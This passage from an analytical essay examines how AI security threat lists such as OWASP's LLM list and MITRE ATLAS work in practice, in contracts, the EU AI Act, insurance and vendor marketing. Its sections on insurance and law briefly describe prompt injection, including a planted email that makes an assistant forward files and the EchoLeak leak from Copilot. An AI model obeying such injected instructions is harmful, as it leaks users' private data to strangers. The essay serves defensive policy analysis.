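OWASP reports more than 10,000 downloads of its 2026 LLM list in the first 48 hours and over 30,000 members in the project's LinkedIn group. These figures measure interest, but not how many developers changed an application because of the list or whether auditors used it to find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

There are good reasons to expect the LLM list to help somewhat, though they show only what it could do. Kiribuchi and colleagues credit it with turning complex ideas into straightforward guidance, and a developer who has never heard of indirect prompt injection is unlikely to defend against it.

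The web Top 10 is old enough for a better test, though its record is hard to interpret. SQL injection and cross-site scripting have been on it in some form since 2003, and in 2025 they were still the top two in MITRE's ranking of reported weaknesses. This does not prove that the list failed, since there is now more software and more people are looking for flaws. Cross-site request forgery is a more hopeful case because testers seldom found it by 2017, but web frameworks may have built in defences against it without any influence from the list.

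A rising pass rate (the share of applications with none of the listed flaws) would not settle the question either. Companies that test their software against the list are probably more careful than others to begin with. The tests also change with each edition, so an application could pass one edition and fail the next without any change to its code.

The 2017 web edition created something close to a natural experiment, because OWASP added insecure deserialisation to the list but left server-side request forgery (SSRF) off until 2021. A testing company with records on both could check whether deserialisation flaws declined faster than SSRF flaws during those four years, using the same tests on the same customers' applications throughout. The comparison would be imperfect because deserialisation had already received a lot of publicity in 2015, but it would still be much better evidence than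 a download count.

If the web list helped, it may have done so mainly through framework makers, who can protect thousands of applications with one change. This approach is less promising for prompt injection, because a framework can require approval before an assistant sends mail but can't create the boundary between instructions and data that language models lack.

### Lists in contracts and laws

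Coverage figures can be used for reporting to customers as well as for self-assessment. WA SOC's *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, from the Western Australian government's security operations centre, is a checklist for organisations to assess their own detection against ATT&CK. It also calls for service providers to report their detection coverage monthly and incidents within 24 hours.

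This is sensible as a high-level self-assessment, because a team with no relevant logs should find that out. But a provider that has to report coverage every month has a reason to increase it, and the easiest way is to write one simple rule for each empty box. The customer could reduce this incentive by also asking for implementation coverage and the results of recent tests with varied attacks.

Contracts that cite entries in the OWASP LLM list by number should name the edition, or the two sides could disagree about which risk the supplier promised to address.

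Lists written into law stay the same while attacks change. According to Zhou and colleagues, Article 15 of the EU AI Act lists the attacks that high-risk systems must withstand: poisoning of data or models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not name prompt injection, which OWASP's LLM list has ranked first in every edition.

The timing explains much of this. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 17 months before prompt injection had a name, but the final text dates from June 2024, ten months after the first OWASP LLM list, so legislators had some time to add prompt injection. OWASP has since published two more editions, while a change to Article 15 would have to go back through the EU's legislative process.

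The omission may matter less in court than it seems. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model make a mistake, and a regulator could reasonably argue that a planted email is one. Prompt injection can also lead to a breach of confidentiality. Article 55 separately requires adversarial testing for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and a competent tester would almost certainly try prompt injection.

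The greater danger is that a company treats the named attacks as a complete checklist. It might then spend its effort trying to check training data it cannot inspect and neglect the emails its assistant reads every day. A law could avoid this by imposing a general duty to resist foreseeable attacks and leaving the examples to technical standards, which are easier to revise. However, companies would then be less certain about what the law requires.

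Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including OWASP's LLM list, ATLAS and the EU Act, and found that none requires that customers be able to verify which model processed a request or how much usage they should pay for. A buyer could insist on every item in all seven and still be unable to tell if a reseller had substituted a cheaper model.

### Threat lists and insurance

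Classifying threats is harder for insurers, because the label can determine who pays. Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats, mostly from OWASP and MITRE lists, with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. Three people coded each of the 1,430 pairs from public documents. For about two thirds of the pairs, they found that the threat did not apply or that there was too little evidence to tell.

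| Public position | Pairs | Share of pairs with a position |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 53% |
| Neither promised nor excluded | 127 | 28% |
| Expressly excluded | 91 | 20% |

The first row is an upper limit because the coders counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, even though the policy might contain conditions that defeat a claim. Many of the threats also overlap. For example, prompt injection and indirect prompt injection are separate entries, although Leung and colleagues say they almost always occur together for insurance purposes.

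Eight products claim to cover data poisoning, the same number as for made-up answers and for sensitive information disclosure. None expressly covers or excludes what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. The email assistant has all three, as Copilot did when the EchoLeak attack worked.

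Insurers might still pay for an attack like EchoLeak, because a policy usually covers a loss, whereas the trifecta is a way of building an application. A company might claim for the leaked data under sensitive information disclosure, which several insurers say they cover. The same incident therefore looks uninsured under one entry and insured under another, and a buyer cannot tell from a count of covered entries which one an insurer would apply.

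Some older cyber policies pay for unauthorised access to a computer system, and Leung and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether prompt injection qualifies. When a stranger's email makes an assistant forward a file, for example, the stranger never logs in and the assistant has permission to read the file. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that is unauthorised access. Developers don't need a threat list to settle this, so an insurer that borrows the list's headings still has to define the event that triggers payment.

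Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of the trifecta's three elements from an application's design before relying on insurance. Insurers could encourage this by asking about it before they sell a policy. One insurer, AIUC, already ties its cover to an audit against the AIUC-1 standard. Such requirements could change behaviour more than a free list does, provided that the auditor tests the application instead of just completing a checklist.

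### Vendors who write the lists and sell against them

Security companies help pay for the lists, write parts of them and sell products that they say address the listed risks. F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo began sponsoring OWASP's generative AI project in 2026. Five vendors endorsed the new LLM list in OWASP's announcement, and the project also runs a directory of security products.

The larger risk is that a vendor gives extra weight to the threats its product addresses, not that it invents a threat. Broad categories make this easier. A company with a filter for known jailbreaks can truthfully advertise protection against prompt injection, and few buyers will ask whether the filter also covers email. According to Maiorano, several large vendors of attack simulation tools have added modules for language models but do not publish results for each OWASP category, so buyers cannot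 compare them.

Vendors' comparisons of the lists deserve the same caution. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), who work for Cisco, rate several frameworks on seven dimensions. Cisco's framework gets "Yes" on all seven, while OWASP's lists and ATLAS get one "Yes" each. This is unsurprising, because Cisco designed its framework around those dimensions. At least one rating also looks wrong. ATLAS gets "No" for agents and tools in December 2025, two or three months after MITRE had added 14 entries on attacks against agents.

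Cisco's framework may still be useful because its 40 techniques and 112 narrower variants could give a tester much more detail than a list of ten. Its value depends on whether the classes are clear and up to date, which independent testers could check without relying on Cisco's ratings.

Excluding vendors would make the lists worse. Vendors' researchers found EchoLeak and several of the flaws in OpenClaw, and Zenity supplied many of the agent techniques in ATLAS. A company that monitors thousands of customers' systems can see attacks that an academic or a volunteer would never encounter. The OWASP project's free advice also includes steps that require no purchase, such as removing tools an assistant does not need.

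MITRE's work on coverage shows that vendors can support research that makes their own marketing harder. CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Microsoft, which all sell detection products, took part in the project that produced Feffer's measure. AttackIQ, which sells security testing and may benefit from doubts about coverage claims, also took part. The project also included two large users of detection products, HCA Healthcare and Lloyds Banking Group. Including customers is a good safeguard because gaps in coverage leave them exposed.

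OWASP could publish, for each entry, who proposed it, what evidence they supplied and whether they sell a related product. Maiorano's test programs and prompts are public, so a buyer could protect itself more directly by asking vendors to run them slowly, with new wording and with attacks hidden in documents, before paying for claimed coverage.
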